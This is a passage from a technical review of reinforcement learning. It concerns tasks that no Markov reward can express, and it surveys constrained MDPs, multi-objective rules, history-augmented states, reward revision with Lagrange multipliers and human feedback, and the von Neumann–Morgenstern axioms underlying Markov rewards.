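Requiring a deterministic policy makes a constrained problem harder to solve. When policies can be random, the possible occupancy measures form a convex region, and linear programming can efficiently find the best point that satisfies the constraints. Deterministic policies correspond only to the corners of the region before the constraints are applied, and finding the best corner that satisfies the constraints is NP-hard.

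With one constraint, a good approximation is still possible. McMahan's algorithm minimises cost while meeting a demand for value, rather than maximising value within a cost budget. At each step, the agent chooses an action and decides how much of the remaining value each possible next state must deliver. These demands become part of the state, and rounding them keeps their number manageable. The algorithm gets as close to the best value as the designer specifies, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the required accuracy. McMahan works mainly with episodes of fixed length and covers discounted problems as an extension.

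The XOR task needs two constraints, and McMahan notes that the problem becomes provably inapproximable with more than one of the constraints he studies. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers one such type, where a running total must stay within budget at every step. It proves that finding the best policy is NP-complete even with one state, two actions and one constraint. With two or more constraints, even finding a policy that satisfies them is NP-hard.

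In a cycle of states, for example, the agent might choose between actions a1 and a2 in each state. If a1 earns nothing and a2 earns a different amount in each state, a policy amounts to a choice of which amounts to include. Finding a policy whose total falls between two very close limits is then subset sum, the NP-hard problem of picking numbers from a list that add up to a target. This difficulty matters when the designer has written the constraints from a general description and relies on the agent to find a policy that fits. It doesn't matter when there are only four policies, or when she has a short list of acceptable policies and can check each one.

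Besides forbidding randomness, the designer has to require a stationary policy, because a deterministic policy can still change over time. An agent could take a1 in both states on one round trip, a2 in both on the next, and keep alternating. Its discounted count of a2 is 4.48, which is within the limits, but it fails on every round trip. McMahan's deterministic policies may depend on history, so they include this one.

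### Limits that apply after every history

Gan and Mandal keep random policies but strengthen the constraints. They object that an ordinary constraint limits only the expected total cost from the start, so an agent can offset high-cost trajectories with low-cost ones. They instead require the expected future cost to stay within a limit after every history the agent might reach. For example, a robot that arrives in a crowded passage must have an acceptable collision risk from that point on, even if its average risk was low when it set out.

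This rules out the coin toss between pi11 and pi22. Once the agent has taken a1 in s0, it is committed to pi11 and its expected future uses of a2 are 0, below the limit of 2. After a2, the figure is 10, above the limit of 8. (Gan and Mandal's model has a single cost, so this task would need a version with two.)

But an agent that picks every action at random still satisfies the limits, because its expected number of further uses of a2 is always 5. A policy that alternates between a1 and a2 round trips also satisfies them, since its future total stays between 4.4 and 5.6. The limits constrain how often the agent uses a2 from now on, but the designer cares about whether it uses a2 in exactly one of the two states.

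Stronger constraints also change which policies are best. In one of Gan and Mandal's examples, an episode starts in s1 or s2 with equal probability and then moves to s3, where action b brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 from s1 and 1 from s2. A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities in s3 wherever the episode began, so it must avoid b altogether and earns nothing. A history-dependent policy can take b only when the episode began in s2, and earns γ/2 on average.

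Finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy is NP-hard in this setting, but Gan and Mandal give a polynomial-time approximation algorithm for policies that use history. The algorithm computes which pairs of future reward and future cost the agent can achieve from each state. The agent starts with a target pair, picks an action, and receives a new target for the state it reaches, so it needs to remember only two numbers, however long the history. The resulting policy comes within ε of the best reward and exceeds each cost limit by at most δ.

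### Objectives that no single reward can match

Limits are only one way to judge a policy by several totals. Skalse and Abate study such rules in general and ask when one Markov reward would rank all policies, including random ones, in the same order. Their Theorem 1 gives the answer: only when the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Because value is linear in the occupancy measure, a value that depends only on the separate totals must be a linear function of them as well. The theorem therefore excludes four natural rules except in degenerate cases:

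| Rule | How it compares two policies | When one reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| LexMax | By the first total, with later totals breaking ties | All rewards that matter rank policies in the same or exactly opposite order |
| MaxMin | By each policy's lowest total | One total is never higher than any other |
| MaxSat | By how many totals reach their limits | No limit separates any two policies |
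| ConSat | By the first total until it reaches a limit, then by the second | The limit separates no policies, or both rewards rank policies identically |

MaxMin, one such rule, gives the designer exactly what they wanted among deterministic stationary policies. Let one reward count uses of a1 and the other uses of a2. The lower count is 4.74 for both pi12 and pi21, and 0 for both pi11 and pi22, so MaxMin gives the acceptable policies equal value and ranks them above the unacceptable ones. Once random policies are allowed, though, the coin toss between pi11 and pi22 scores 5, higher than both acceptable policies. This makes it optimal under MaxMin, whereas Miura's constraints only made it acceptable.

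Skalse and Abate's second class is risk-sensitive tasks. A designer may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, even though the second earns 5.5 on average. Economists model this by maximising the expected value of a concave function of the total reward, such as its logarithm. Theorem 2 shows that no second Markov reward has a total equal to this function of the first reward's total. This is because, if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all trajectories identically, one total must be a constant multiple of the other plus a constant. The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those the environment rules out. In an environment shaped like a tree, where the agent never returns to a state, a suitable reward can exist, but the designer would have to know the environment in detail to write it.

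The third class, modal tasks, concerns what an agent could do. For example, "You should always be able to return to the start state" requires a robot only to keep a return possible. Theorem 3 shows that an ordinary reward can express any modal task in any one environment, but that, except in trivial cases, no single reward expresses the task in all environments. Modal tasks are therefore expressible by the standard used for the XOR task, which fixes the environment. Skalse and Abate reply that to write such a reward, the designer would have to list every state from which a return is possible, and that reinforcement learning is meant to let designers specify tasks in environments they don't know.

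They also sketch algorithms for two of the classes. For several rewards, the designer writes a smooth function of the totals, and the agent adjusts its policy in whatever direction increases that function. A smooth version of MaxMin, for example, is

Σ Jᵢ e^(−αJᵢ) / Σ e^(−αJᵢ),

where Jᵢ is the i-th total and a larger α brings the result closer to the true minimum. In the two-state example, an agent that starts at pi12 would move a short way towards randomness and stop when it took a2 in s0 5% of the time, which makes the two counts equal. That may be close enough in practice, although nothing in the objective would keep an agent that started elsewhere near an acceptable policy.

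For modal tasks, the agent learns to estimate how well it could do at other tasks, such as returning to the start, while it pursues the main one. The main reward can then depend on these estimates, for instance by shrinking to zero in states from which the agent cannot get back to the start. Skalse and Abate did not implement or test either algorithm. Specialised methods already exist for LexMax, ConSat and some risk-sensitive tasks, including algorithms that adjust the penalty for breaking a constraint as training proceeds.

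### Adding the accumulated return to the state

Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, therefore add this amount to the state. They call it the stock, and it changes after each reward r by the rule

new stock = (old stock + r) / γ.

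Dividing by γ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future rewards, which count for less the later they arrive. The designer can choose the starting stock. If she wants a total of exactly 3, she can start it at −3 and make the agent's goal to end as close to zero as possible.

The method estimates the whole probability distribution of the total from each state and stock, whereas ordinary dynamic programming estimates only the average. It then picks the actions whose distributions best meet the goal. In problems with a fixed end and no discounting, it can maximise the expected value of any function of the total. With discounting and no fixed end, the guarantees require a function that has a bounded slope and ranks distributions the same way when all totals are multiplied by γ. Distance from a target and shortfall below a limit meet these conditions, but exponential utility, a standard model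 of risk aversion, does not.

For goals of this form, an ordinary reward on the enlarged state gives the same result. If the goal is to hit a target, the designer can reward the agent with |stock| − |stock + r| at each step, which is how much closer the step brings it to the target. In these cases, the method is another way to give the reward a memory, in this case a running total.

Ávila Pires and colleagues built a neural-network agent on this principle and trained it in grids of 16 cells. In one grid, the agent could collect rewards of 2 in one corner and −1 in another. A single trained agent, given different starting stocks, came close to every total they asked for. Averaged over 30 training runs, it reached 6.95 for a target of 7, 3.00 for 3 and −7.87 for −8. In another grid, a prize of 1 lay in a safe corner and a prize of 3 lay behind cells that gave a reward of −2 half the time. When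 the goal was to maximize the average of only the worst outcomes, the agent mostly took the safe prize. It took the risky one more often as the goal moved closer to the ordinary average.

Combining a limit with a second goal was harder. The agent had to finish as quickly as possible while keeping another total above a limit, with a penalty of 50 per unit of shortfall. At a limit of −7, the quickest route took three steps and the agent averaged 3.4. At −6, the same route was still just within the limit, but the agent averaged 4.9 steps. Raising the penalty to 500 made the agent more cautious, and it averaged 6 steps even at −7. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that a large penalty magnifies small errors in the estimated distributions.

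They also trained an agent to reach chosen scores in the video game Pong. The agent averaged 1.90 for a target of 2 and −3.97 for a target of −4, but only 2.26 for a target of 4, probably because its training included too few high-scoring games. They had to cut the games to 25 seconds because by then discounting had reduced the effect of a point to about a third of its original size.

Because the method uses each trajectory's total, it can penalise failures that an average hides. In the XOR task, the designer can penalise each trajectory by how far its a2 count falls outside the limits of 2 and 8. A trajectory from pi11 is 2 below the lower limit and one from pi22 is 2 above the upper limit, so a coin toss between the two policies has an expected penalty of 2, while pi12 and pi21 have none. The policy that takes a1 on one round trip and a2 on the next also gets no penalty, because its count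 is always 4.48. To exclude it, the designer has to record which action the agent last took in s0, and once the reward can depend on that record, she no longer needs the limits.

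## Revising the reward as the policy changes

A designer can relax a task, set limits or give the reward a memory before the agent has learned anything. She can also wait to see which policy the agent learns and write the next reward in response. In the two-state example, each reward then only has to move the agent from its current policy to a better one, rather than rank all four policies correctly. No single reward can rank pi12 above pi11 and also pi21 above pi22, but two rewards given at different times can, because the identity relates the four policies' values only under the same reward.

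Abel and colleagues suggest something similar for a different reason. They prove that a task can have a Markov reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them (Theorem 4.7). Suppose a designer wants pi11 to rank first, pi12 and pi21 to tie, and pi22 to rank last. If the agent starts in s0, she can give 0.9 for a1 in s0 and 1 for a1 in s1. If it starts in s1, she has to swap the two numbers, and no reward works for both starts. A designer who doesn't know the environment may therefore choose the wrong reward. Abel and colleagues propose extending their algorithms to let the designer and agent react to each other. They don't develop the idea, but the same exchange might help with a task that no Markov reward expresses even in a known environment.

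### Correcting one state at a time

Suppose the agent has learned pi11. The designer sees that it takes a1 in s1 and concludes that it should take a2 in s0. By the same reasoning, it should take a2 in s1. If she rewards both changes, the agent learns pi22. Her next reward favours a1 in both states, and the agent goes back to pi11. Each correction would be right if the agent's action in the other state stayed the same, but both actions change at once.

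She can stop the cycle by holding one state fixed. In the table, each reward gives 1 for the actions listed and 0 for the others.

| Current policy | Reward that corrects both states | Next policy | Reward that corrects only s1 | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi11 | a2 in s0, a2 in s1 | pi22 | a1 in s0, a2 in s1 | pi12 |
| pi12 | a1 in s0, a2 in s1 | pi12 | a1 in s0, a2 in s1 | pi12 |
| pi21 | a2 in s0, a1 in s1 | pi21 | a2 in s0, a1 in s1 | pi21 |
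| pi22 | a1 in s0, a1 in s1 | pi11 | a2 in s0, a1 in s1 | pi21 |

Correcting only s1 leads to an acceptable policy within one round from any starting point. The reward used in that round is an ordinary single-policy reward, which the designer could have written at the outset, but waiting lets her fit it to the agent's current policy. If the agent already follows pi21, a fixed reward for pi12 would push it through unacceptable behaviour, whereas the revised reward would keep it at pi21.

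In larger environments, correcting one state at a time can get stuck. Suppose the robot is on a ring of eight cells and the designer judges only whether it gets all the way round. Only 16 of the 254 unacceptable policies can be made acceptable by changing the action in one cell. With the other 238, any such change still leaves the robot moving back and forth, so she has no basis for preferring one change to another. She needs a finer measure of progress, such as the number of cells in which the robot moves in its more common direction.

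### Rewards that follow the slope of a cost

If the designer can write her measure of progress as a function of the occupancy measure, she can derive each reward from that function. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies the case where the function is a convex cost f that the agent should minimise. (A function is convex if its value at an average of two points is never more than the average of its values at those two points.) One version of the paper's method works as follows.

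1. Average the occupancy measures of all the policies so far.
2. Compute the gradient of f at this average, which gives the rate at which the cost would rise if the agent took each action in each state slightly more often.
3. Use the negative of the gradient as the next reward.
4. Train the agent on this reward with any standard algorithm, and include the new policy in the average.

In each round, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. One can also see the procedure as a game in which one player picks rewards and the other picks policies. Zahavy and colleagues prove that if both players' choices are good enough on average, the objective value of the average policy is within order 1/√K of the minimum after K rounds.

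Some of these objectives have no Markov reward. In pure exploration, for example, the agent should spread its visits as evenly as possible across the environment. The best policy may have to choose at random, but every Markov reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, so no fixed reward can then make the random policy the only optimal one. The revised reward is highest for the parts of the environment the agent has visited least so far. As the agent visits one part more, the reward there falls and another part becomes more rewarding by comparison.

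The XOR task is different because its unacceptable policies can average out to the target. Suppose the designer aims for 5 discounted uses of a2 and sets the cost to (n − 5)², where n is the average number of discounted uses so far. The reward for a2 is then 2(5 − n), and a1 earns nothing. If the agent starts with pi11, n is 0 and a2 earns 10, so the agent learns pi22. The average is now exactly 5 and the cost is zero, so the method has met its objective by using each unacceptable policy once. Each acceptable policy would have a cost of 0.07, because it uses a2 either 4.74 or 5.26 times.

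Copying an expert can go wrong in the same way. In apprenticeship learning, the agent is given no reward and tries to match the occupancy measure of demonstrations. If it minimizes the squared distance between the two occupancy measures, the reward for each action is proportional to how much more often the expert takes it than the agent has on average. Suppose half the demonstrations follow pi12 and half follow pi21. An agent that starts with pi11 gets a reward for a2 in both states and switches to pi22. The average occupancy measure of its two policies matches the expert's exactly, but neither policy does the task.

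A different convex cost wouldn't help. As with constraints, any convex cost that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes it optimal to choose between the unacceptable ones by coin toss.

The designer can do better with a cost that isn't convex. Let m be the discounted number of times that the agent takes the action pi12 would take, and let the cost be −(m − 5)². The value of m is 10 for pi12, 0 for pi21, 5.26 for pi11 and 4.74 for pi22, so the cost is −25 for the acceptable policies and −0.07 for the others. If the designer uses the slope at the current policy instead of the average, the reward is 2(m − 5) for each action that pi12 would take. An agent that starts with pi11 gets a reward of 0.53 for these actions and learns pi12. An agent that starts with pi22 gets −0.53 for them, so it avoids them and learns pi21.

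This cost is concave, so whenever the agent improves its reward, the cost falls by at least as much. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so an agent that changes its policy only when the reward improves can't cycle. The guarantee of Zahavy and colleagues doesn't apply, because their method gives only upper and lower bounds on the best achievable cost when the cost isn't convex. In effect, the designer is rewarding whichever acceptable policy the agent already resembles more, which she can do directly if the list of acceptable policies is short.

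### Prices for breaking a limit

A designer with constraints can also revise the reward automatically. She attaches a price to each limit, adds the prices to the reward, and adjusts them as the agent trains. With an objective r₀ and limits that require the average of each rᵢ to be at least cᵢ, the agent's reward is

r₀ + Σ λᵢ(rᵢ − cᵢ),

where λᵢ is the price of the i-th limit. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, divide time into epochs and update each price after every epoch:

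new λᵢ = max(0, λᵢ − η × (average rᵢ in the epoch − cᵢ)).

The step size η controls how fast the Lagrange multipliers change. A multiplier rises when the agent violates the corresponding constraint and falls when the agent does better than the constraint requires.

Many constrained methods update Lagrange multipliers this way on the assumption that they will settle, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a simple example where the policies never do. An agent moves between a base, R0, and two regions, R1 and R2, and must pass through the base to get from one region to the other. It should spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The best policy picks each available action with a probability of one half. A deterministic stationary policy always leaves the base for the same region, so in the long run it never visits the other.

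Here r₀ is 1 at the base, and the agent earns a separate reward in each region. When both region rewards are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, the most it can. When one is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. When both equal 1, every policy is optimal. No choice of region rewards makes only the right behaviour optimal.

Updating the multipliers still works, because the agent keeps switching between regions. The longer it stays away from a region, the higher that region's multiplier rises, until the agent goes there and the multiplier falls again. In a test with 1,000 epochs of ten steps, the probability of staying in R1 jumped between 0 and 1. The agent never spent exactly a third of an epoch there, but the average over all epochs was a third. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the trajectory satisfies every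 limit in the long run with probability one. Its average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest amount by which a single step can miss or exceed a limit. But the guarantee covers the whole trajectory, so a designer who stops at some epoch and keeps that policy may get one that breaks the limits.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the Lagrange multipliers, which weight each requirement in the reward, to the state. The agent trains in advance on many different multipliers and learns what to do at each. Once it is in use, only the multipliers change, and the agent responds immediately. Without them in the state, it has to relearn its policy whenever they change. In one run of an ordinary method, a multiplier passed the value at which the policy should switch at around epoch 382,000, but the policy didn't change until around epoch 390,000. In a larger test, an agent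 had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. The trained agent met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

A Lagrange multiplier records how far the agent has fallen behind on a constraint, so adding it to the state is another way to let the reward depend on the past. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) instead tracks the constraint total and rewards the agent according to how each step changes a function of that total. This reward stays bounded, whereas an earlier method gave an infinite penalty once the agent broke a constraint.

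Whether Lagrange multipliers help with the XOR task depends on how often they change. Suppose a2 must make up at least 20% and at most 80% of the agent's actions, the agent has no other objective, both multipliers start at zero, and the step size η is 1. If the multipliers change after each round trip and the agent starts with pi11, the lower limit's multiplier rises to 0.2. The agent now receives a reward of 0.2 for each a2, so it switches to pi22. The lower limit's multiplier then falls back to zero and the upper limit's rises to 0.2, so the agent returns to pi11. It keeps alternating, so it stays within the limits on average but fails the task on every round trip.

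The same limits work if the multipliers change after every step instead. Taking a1 in s0 raises the lower limit's multiplier to 0.2, so the agent takes a2 in s1. The upper limit's multiplier is then 0.2 and the other is zero, so the agent takes a1 in s0 again and follows pi12 from then on. If its first action was a2, it follows pi21. The multipliers now record the agent's last action, which is the information the task requires. This is partly luck, because the agent changes state at every step, so the task happens to amount to alternating actions.

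### Learning from a person's reactions

Costs and prices follow formulas, but often the designer just watches the agent and reacts. The proposal by Abel and colleagues drew on *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017). In that paper's model, a person has a hidden reward that stays the same across many tasks, and each task adds a known reward. For a self-driving car, the known reward might be for completing a parallel park, while the hidden one covers things that are hard to write down, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and if it is more than ε worse than the best policy, the person demonstrates the best one.

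If the agent can choose the tasks, it can find the hidden reward by binary search. Amin and colleagues build an environment in which the agent either stays in a state or leaves for a reference state where the reward is zero. The person stays only if the hidden reward plus the task's own reward is at least zero. Each demonstration therefore halves the possible range of the hidden reward in every state at once. If each hidden reward lies between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations are enough to find them all to within 0.001, however many states there are.

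If someone else chooses the tasks, the agent keeps a region of possible hidden rewards and acts on the reward at its centre. Each demonstration cuts away about half of the region. With d + 1 states, the agent makes at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) mistakes, which is about 860 for ten states and ε = 0.1. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε) for any method.

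This approach assumes that the person has a fixed reward that nobody has managed to write down, and only the agent's estimate of it changes. Someone with the XOR task in mind might demonstrate pi12 one day and pi21 the next. Any Markov reward that fits both makes all four policies tie, so an agent that fits the demonstrations more closely learns less about which policies the person wants.

People who give feedback instead of demonstrations don't seem to follow a fixed reward. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green cells. The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two episodes it was bad (it walked straight through the green), alright (it took a safe but longer route) or good (it took the shortest safe route). In the third episode,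 every dog took the longer route. On average, participants praised that episode's first step if it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise. On a scale from −50 to 50, their mean rating was 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore treat feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the current policy would do on average:

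A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The advantage of action a in state s is Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a in s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the value of following that policy from s. As the agent adopts a good action, its advantage shrinks to zero, so the trainer can stop praising it. The COACH algorithm makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback. If the feedback equals the advantage under some fixed reward, COACH converges to a local optimum for that reward.

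No fixed reward expresses the XOR task, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, but this kind of feedback suits the task well. A trainer can praise a2 in s1 while the agent takes a1 in s0 and criticise it otherwise. Suppose the agent takes a1 with probability 0.9 in s0 and 0.8 in s1. The trainer discourages a1 in both states, as in the cycle between pi11 and pi22, but COACH changes the probabilities in small steps. The probability in s1 is nearer to one half and drops below it first. The trainer then encourages a1 in s0, the two probabilities move apart, and the agent ends up with pi12. Only an agent whose two probabilities stay exactly equal would get stuck, choosing at random in both states.

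The experiments with COACH don't test this, because ordinary rewards could probably have expressed all the behaviours involved. One of the researchers, who was more expert than a typical trainer, taught a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball or going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER, an earlier method that treats feedback as examples of a fixed reward, the robot tended to lose behaviours it had learned. In one case, the trainer had used many quick rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw the ball. When the trainer later gave a single, weaker reward for staying still, the robot drove forward, because the new example lowered TAMER's estimate of the reward for staying still. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to agents that learn from raw pixels in the video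 game Minecraft.

### Teachers and language models that rewrite rewards

A teacher can also adapt a reward that already expresses the task. In the adaptive version of ExpRD from Devidze's thesis, the teacher keeps redesigning the reward as the learner improves. In the four-room grid, three learners with different starting policies got different rewards. In another method from the thesis, the agent has no teacher and builds its own reward signals from exploration bonuses and other internal rewards. Both methods are meant to speed up learning when the original reward is correct but gives too little guidance, so neither addresses tasks that no Markov reward can express.

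Language models can do the teacher's job. The model writes a reward as a short program, an agent trains on it, and the model uses the results to write a better version. This can fix a reward that is badly scaled or that the agent has learned to exploit. But the identity still applies if the search ends with one program that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose someone scores each program by how often the trained agent does the XOR task correctly. The single-policy reward for pi12 gets a perfect score, so the search stops there. This relaxes the task to a single policy, perhaps without anyone noticing. If the program can store the agent's earlier actions, it is a reward with memory. The method counts as revising the reward in the sense discussed here only if the model keeps rewriting the reward while the same agent trains.

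### What the designer gives up

Each time the designer revises the reward, the agent needs more training. If the gap after K rounds is of order 1/√K, making it ten times smaller may take a hundred times as many rounds. Zahavy and colleagues estimate that training the agent almost to the optimum in each round takes on the order of 1/ε³ samples to bring the objective within ε of its best value. Updating the policy only slightly each round reduces this to about 1/ε², provided the designer can compute each new reward without collecting more data.

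A designer who revises the reward also has no single reward to inspect afterwards. In the cycle between pi11 and pi22, one reward favours a2 everywhere and the next favours a1 everywhere. Neither resembles the task, and averaging them gives every action the same reward. Someone who trains a new agent on the final reward alone will get pi11 or pi22. Even when the process ends with an acceptable policy, the final reward may rank another acceptable policy last. For example, the reward for pi12 ranks pi21 last. To check or repeat the work, people need the rule that produced the rewards and the policies that rule took as input.

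The rule depends on what the designer measures. If she looks only at averages over many episodes, an agent that alternates between pi11 and pi22 appears to be doing what she wants. She would catch it immediately by checking individual round trips. People also tend to give less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers may do this deliberately, since a good action needs less praise once the agent has adopted it, or may be getting tired. An occasional wrong revision does little harm. If the designer wrongly pushes an agent from pi12 to pi11, her next correct revision brings it back, whereas a mistake in a fixed reward lasts until someone finds it.

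## Whether the task itself is at fault

The responses so far all take the designer's task as given and look for a way to get an agent to do it. But when no Markov reward expresses a task, the designer could also conclude that the task itself is flawed. If her preferences are incoherent, she should correct them, because a richer kind of reward would only train an agent to pursue a confused goal. If they are coherent, the problem is that Markov rewards are too limited to express them.

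Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which conditions a preference must meet for a Markov reward to express it. Every inexpressible task therefore breaks at least one of these conditions, and whether the designer should change her mind about the task depends on which ones it breaks.

### The conditions for a Markov reward

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries that produce one history or another with given probabilities. The environment plays no part in the goal and only limits which histories can occur. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms place four conditions on such preferences:

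- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

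These four guarantee a utility u for whole histories. To get a reward for individual steps, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that each step t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that putting t in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by γ(t):

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B)).

One can also state the axiom without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries. The first gives t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and B otherwise. The second gives t·B with that same probability and A otherwise. If γ(t) is 1, both lotteries are fair coin tosses, and the axiom requires the designer not to care whether the step t delays history A or history B.

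The Markov Reward Theorem states that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some reward r and discount γ give u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every step t and history h. The equation follows from the axioms in one line when the empty history has a utility of zero and replaces B, and r(t) is defined as the utility of t alone.

A designer whose preferences satisfy the axioms can also find her reward efficiently, because the number of comparisons depends on the number of possible steps rather than the much larger number of policies. To find the utilities of single steps and of steps taken twice in a row, she compares them with mixtures of the best and worst of them. The utility of taking step t twice is u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), so she can work out γ(t) whenever r(t) isn't zero.

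### What each failure breaks

In the two-state example, the action the designer wants in s1 depends on what the agent did in s0. After a1 she prefers a2, and after a2 she prefers a1. Let A be the history in which the agent takes a2 in s1, and B the one in which it takes a1 there. Under temporal indifference, her preference after a1 in s0 requires u(A) > u(B), while her preference after a2 in s0 requires u(B) > u(A). An earlier step can shrink a preference or erase it, but it can't reverse one, because γ(t) is never negative. (Bowling and colleagues give only the case where the agent took a1 in s0. That case alone is consistent with the axiom, so the contradiction needs both.)

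The theorem lets the discount vary from step to step, which the earlier definition of a Markov reward did not. This makes some new rankings expressible. For example, suppose a1 in s0 and a2 in s1 each give a reward of 1, and the other actions give nothing. The discount is 0.9, except that it is zero after a2 in s1, as if the episode ended there. The values of pi11, pi12, pi22 and pi21 are then 5.26, 1.9, 0.9 and 0. With a fixed discount, pi22 would have to rank last whenever pi11 ranked first. But a variable discount doesn't help with the XOR task. If pi12 and pi21 are both optimal, either both actions are equally good in s1 or a discount of zero makes the choice there irrelevant. In both cases, an unacceptable policy is also optimal.

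The unreached-state failure has a different cause. Bowling and colleagues link policies to histories by assuming that the designer prefers one policy to another if, from some history length onwards, she prefers the lottery over histories that it produces. When the agent never reaches s1, pi21 and pi22 produce identical lotteries, so a designer who accepts only pi21 breaks this assumption but none of the axioms. She may have a good reason, such as doubt about whether s1 is out of reach, in which case she should correct her model of the environment. If the corrected model gives every policy even a small chance of reaching every state, some Markov reward makes pi21 the only optimal policy.

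In a third kind of failure, the designer's preferences violate independence. In the earlier example with two rooms, a coin flip sends the agent to one room for the whole episode, and the designer wants it to use a different action in each. If the agent takes a1 in the first room, she wants a2 in the second, and if it takes a2 in the first, she wants a1 in the second. When she compares the two actions for the second room, the half of the lottery that concerns the first room is the same on both sides. Independence requires her to ignore that half, so her preference shouldn't depend on it.

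| Task | What it breaks | Does a reward with memory help? |
|---|---|---|
| Different actions in s0 and s1 | Temporal indifference | Yes |
| Only pi21, where the agent never reaches s1 | The link between policies and histories | No |
| Different actions in two rooms, with one room per episode | Independence | No |

### Which lotteries independence applies to

Miura instead suggests that sets of acceptable policies like the XOR pair violate independence. Miura makes this suggestion in one sentence about future work, without specifying the lotteries involved. But the paper compares policies by their occupancy measures, which offers a way to reconcile the two diagnoses.

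Multiplying an occupancy measure by 1 − γ makes its entries add up to 1, which turns it into a lottery over single steps. If the agent is interrupted with probability 1 − γ at every step, each entry is the probability that it is taking a given action in a given state when the interruption comes. A coin toss between pi12 and pi21 has the same average occupancy measure as one between pi11 and pi22, so the two tosses are the same lottery. If the designer's preferences obeyed independence over these lotteries, she would still have to prefer the first toss to the second. The XOR task therefore violates independence over occupancy measures.

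The two tosses are different lotteries over histories. The first always produces a history in which the agent alternates between actions, and the second always produces one in which it repeats the same action, so preferring the first involves no contradiction. The XOR task can also satisfy independence over all lotteries of histories, because ranking lotteries by the expected total of the earlier three-state reward with memory satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Under that reward, the first toss is worth 4.74 and the second is worth 0.

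In the two-room task, a coin toss between the two acceptable policies produces the same lottery over histories and the same occupancy measure as a coin toss between the two unacceptable ones. So independence fails whichever lotteries one uses.

The two diagnoses are compatible but have different starting points. Applying the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to lotteries over single steps gives a utility for each state and action, which is already a Markov reward. Someone who compares only occupancy measures has therefore assumed that the order of events doesn't matter. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. It treats orderings of occupancy measures and orderings of lotteries over trajectories as separate formalisms, for this reason or a similar one.

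### Is it irrational to care about the past?

Psychologists have repeatedly shown that people violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Those who see the axioms as conditions on coherent goals can point out that people's choices are poor evidence against them. Bowling and colleagues reply that stating a goal is different from pursuing it well, so someone can have a coherent goal and still choose badly.

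This defence works better for transitivity and independence than for temporal indifference. A doctor may want to give a patient a dose of medicine today unless the patient has already had one. The earlier step reverses the preference, as in the XOR task, and nobody would advise the doctor to correct it. Anyone with such a preference can still assign a consistent utility to every history.

How the designer describes the steps also affects whether a preference satisfies temporal indifference. The XOR task violates the axiom when there are two states but satisfies it once the state records the agent's last action in s0. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting the designer observe more than the agent does, including the state of a machine that tracks relevant events. Because a designer can satisfy the axiom by adding a label to a state, it is better understood as a test of whether the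 state contains everything she cares about than as a test of her rationality.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had used a similar axiom called memorylessness, which requires that the designer prefers A to B exactly when she prefers t·A to t·B. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the other four axioms, memorylessness is equivalent to temporal indifference if γ(t) may also exceed 1.

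A stronger argument for rewards that depend on history comes from combining goals that are each Markov. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) considers an agent that serves several objectives with different discount factors. An earlier workshop paper, *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations* (Pitis, Bailey and Ba, 2022), uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and two further conditions. Pareto indifference requires that if two options are equally good by every objective, they are equally good overall. Dynamic consistency requires that a preference about what to do later stays the same when the time comes.

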